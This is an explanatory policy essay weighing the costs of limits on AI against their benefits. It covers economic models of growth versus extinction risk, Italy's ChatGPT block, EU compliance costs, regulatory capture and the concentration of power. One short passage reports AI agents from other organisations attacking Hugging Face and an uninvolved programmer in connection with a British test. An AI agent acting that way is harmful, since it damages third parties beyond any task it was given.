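A limit on AI can delay benefits, force companies to spend money on compliance, weaken competition, and concentrate power in a few companies or government offices. These burdens fall on different people, and a measure can impose little of one and a lot of another. For example, writing a safety plan takes staff time but delays very little, while a pause needs less paperwork but could postpone a cure that millions of patients are waiting for.

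### How much would a waiting period delay?

Amodei's waiting period is one of the mildest proposed limits on pace. To estimate the most it could slow a company, suppose the company normally finishes a major model every six months. Under the limit, it must wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, and we assume it does no work on the next one in the meantime. It then finishes a model every nine months, or four in three years instead of six, so the pace falls by a third. With a 60-day wait, the pace falls by a quarter.

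If the whole field slowed by a third, time horizons that now double every 3.6 months would double every 5.4 months. That would still be faster than the doubling every seven months that METR reported in March 2025. In a year, the time horizons of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to about 126 hours, instead of about 270.

The real delay would be much shorter, about two months by Lifland's estimate, because research would continue with older models. The rule also restricts only using a model to improve future ones, so a hospital or drug company could use a new model as soon as it was on sale.

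Slowing AI by a third would stretch Amodei's forecast of five to ten years for curing most major diseases to between seven and a half and 15 years, if the pace of AI were the only thing holding cures back. But new drugs also need clinical trials, which often take years and which a limit on AI research would not lengthen. A pause of many years would delay cures more. It would do the most harm to people who died before a cure arrived, and they could not be compensated.

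### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Another year is worthwhile as long as

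yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should use the AI. At 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should never switch it on.

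As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking their lives for more consumption. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption improves wellbeing by the same amount, however rich people are. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

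| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

In Jones's second model, society can either accept a one-time risk of extinction and then enjoy much faster growth, or continue growing at 2% a year without AI. With a coefficient of 2, average wellbeing today is 6 on a scale where death is 0 and unlimited wealth is 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once future benefits are discounted. So society should accept a risk of at most 7.1% in exchange for unlimited wealth.

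The answer changes if AI also extends lives. Jones considers a case where AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk that society should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
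| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer. They can also directly offset the years that people might lose in a catastrophe.

Jones calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up", and the value of both models is in showing which assumptions matter. One assumption is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, and so would accept less risk. With a coefficient of 2 and unlimited wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI lengthens them.

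In the models, people with different incomes would also disagree about limits. With a coefficient of 2, someone with average American consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. A limit that suits people in rich countries may therefore be stricter than people in poor countries would choose, if the benefits of AI would reach them.

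Jones mainly compares using AI now with never using it, but most proposed limits would only delay it. He notes that delay may be the best choice if it gives people time to lower the risk. His second model can be used to calculate how much lower the risk would have to be. In one example, AI would bring unlimited wealth and double lifespans, the coefficient is 2, and the risk of extinction is 5%. During a one-year delay, 0.5% of the population would die whom AI would have saved, and the survivors would wait a year for their wealth. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, to 4.4%. A two-month delay would have to cut it by only about 0.1 points.

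So someone can accept Jones's most optimistic assumptions, under which a 30% risk is better than giving up AI forever, and still support a short delay. But, as in the earlier model of waiting, a delay that leaves the risk unchanged is a pure loss. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of the model for effective altruists, looked for the best length of pause. Its author later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

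### How much is a lower risk worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend on making AI safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in responding to the pandemic.

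His central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. It also assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy for people alive today is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation of the same size as well raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of output a year.

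Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the central case, spending would not be worthwhile if the risk were only 0.1% or if the spending were one-fifth as effective.

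The weakest part of the calculation is how much spending reduces the risk, because nobody has measured it. One per cent of American output is about $290 billion a year, and so few people work on problems such as verification that the field may be unable to use that much well. The result is more useful for judging limits. If a limit reduces output by 1% and lowers the risk of extinction by as much as Jones assumes spending could, it is probably worth the lost output.

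### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Evidence from real restrictions is rare. The clearest case is Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's block on the chatbot to measure how much programmers depended on it. They collected the daily activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. If Italian output changed by more or less than output in the other countries, they attributed the difference to the block.

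The study found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian programmers' output, except that they resolved fewer reported problems, known as "issues". The daily chance that a user closed an issue fell by about 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users did more, and were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty, or distracting them.

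An often-quoted figure, a fall in output of about 50%, makes the block look far more harmful. It comes from an earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The figure measured how likely users affiliated with an organisation were to release a finished version of their software, which happens rarely, and the fall lasted two working days. Their total activity did not change significantly. The 2024 version, with over four times as many users, replaced the 2023 one.

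Italians also found ways around the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of the less detectable entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week. Programmers could also switch to AI tools that remained available, including GitHub Copilot.

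The Italian study is weak evidence about limits on frontier training. Italy withdrew one existing product for a month. A training limit would leave existing products on sale and hold back future ones, which nobody could reach through a virtual private network. The losses from such a limit would build up over years, and the study covered four days. Programmers also depend far more on AI now than they did in 2023. The Italian case is more relevant to the emergency orders in current American bills, which could take a model off the market. The weeks in 2026 when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be a better test, if somebody collected similar data.

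### The price of compliance

The European Commission published cost estimates with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. It expected a typical high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be priced at about €170,000, and its supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the price.

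Researchers working for the Commission also estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. If the company sold a single €170,000 system, the set-up alone would cost more than the product. Spread over 50 systems, the set-up cost would add about €4,000 to €7,000 to each.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers who produced the Commission's figures objected that this treated their worst case as typical, although many companies already followed some of the required practices. Both estimates are out of date, since lawmakers have changed the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. Neither covers frontier developers, because the rules for general-purpose models did not exist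 when the estimates were made.

Estimates for the American state laws are scarcer, but a rough calculation shows how much a company's size matters. Suppose a frontier developer needs 100 extra staff for safety plans, incident reports and audits, at $400,000 each per year, or $40 million in total. That is about 0.06% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September, and 8% for a company with revenue of $500 million a year.

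This is why most of these laws exempt smaller companies. In California and New York, the main duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU has no minimum revenue for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, but its compute threshold leaves out most small developers. A company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

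For the largest developers, conditions that delay a release can cost far more than documentation rules, which require compliance staff. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each week of delay would cost the company about $125 million. Companies therefore have a strong reason to resist conditions that delay releases.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small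 custom models that businesses use.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told CBS News that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will naturally look for another reason why companies ask for regulation.

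Advocates of open models have made the same charge for years. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, Altman and Hassabis of lobbying to achieve regulatory capture. If a law requires developers to monitor users and be able to withdraw a model, it effectively bans open models, and customers have to buy from the few companies that keep their models closed.

Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework was far more detailed on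 overriding state laws than on how to measure danger and who would assess it.

Size thresholds address much of Sacks's complaint about cost. Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a business that adapts a small model for its own use would pay nothing. But a start-up would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor to the leaders. Thresholds based on compute will also have to fall as training becomes more efficient, so they will cover smaller companies. Exempting companies with low revenue would avoid this but leave some dangerous models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and modify.

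The charge that AI companies support limits to exclude rivals also fits some measures better than others. A licence with high fixed costs protects established companies. But a cap on capabilities holds the leader in place while others catch up, and a waiting period that applies only to significantly more capable models delays the leader most. Amodei's plan contains both kinds of measure, and a company interested only in excluding rivals would have left out those that hold back the leader.

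Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. A company that simply wanted weak rules would be unlikely to take this position, though the position still makes Anthropic's proposal the standard for judging the federal law.

Many supporters of limits have no commercial interest in them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and such a ban would hurt every leading AI company. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn about the danger. A September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Opponents have interests too, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and LeCun's employer was publishing open models. A motive doesn't show that an argument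 is wrong, so lawmakers still have to judge each rule by whom it covers and what it prevents.

### Who would gain power?

Even well-designed limits would give somebody new powers. A government that can block a model for safety reasons could also block one whose answers embarrass it. China's approval system already tests chatbots for violations of "core socialist values". Expiry dates and the right to challenge an order make such abuse harder, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act has safeguards of this kind.

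Companies could also gain power. If the leading developers agree to hold back better models, customers have less reason to switch developers, and prices may stay higher. Such an agreement resembles a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Government supervision would reduce the danger, but the companies would still know far more about the technology than the officials.

Having no limits can also concentrate power. If AI research becomes self-accelerating, a company with a lead of a few months could pull far ahead of its rivals and control the most capable systems, even with no agreement in place. How a limit affects competition therefore depends partly on whether progress would otherwise keep spreading quickly or start to favour the leader.

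### The cost of having no limits

Companies don't bear all the damage their models cause, and Jones concludes that leaving AI laboratories alone would almost certainly be worse than some form of intervention. In July, Hugging Face and a programmer who had no part in the British test had to deal with attacks by other organisations' agents. Supporters of limits can't simply count these incidents as harm caused by a lack of limits, because better isolation of the test systems would have prevented both, while slower development might not have prevented either.

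The largest possible loss is from a catastrophe, and estimates of its probability vary enormously. At $10 million per life, each 0.01 percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of about $340 billion for the 340 million people in the United States. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies an expected loss of about $13 trillion, and the surveyed researchers' median of 5% implies $170 trillion. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% implies less than $340 billion. Even $340 billion is far more than companies would spend on safety plans and audits, but it could be less than the cost of a long pause.

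Only the part of the risk that a limit removes counts in its favour. If a two-month delay postpones a catastrophe without preventing it, the gain is two months of normal life, just as postponing a cure by two months loses only two months of its benefits. Both sides sometimes treat a delay as permanent, with critics of limits counting delayed benefits as lost and supporters counting delayed dangers as prevented.

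Very large stakes can also distort the argument in either direction. People can justify almost any restriction by multiplying the value of every human life by an invented probability of extinction, or almost any risk by assuming that AI will soon cure most diseases. Both arguments need evidence that the outcome is likely and that a limit would change it.

Recent work on encryption shows how hard it is to separate the benefits of more capable models from the dangers. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. A strict limit on training might have delayed the discovery of this weakness. Without restraint on release, attackers could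 have used the same models before the cryptographers heard about it.
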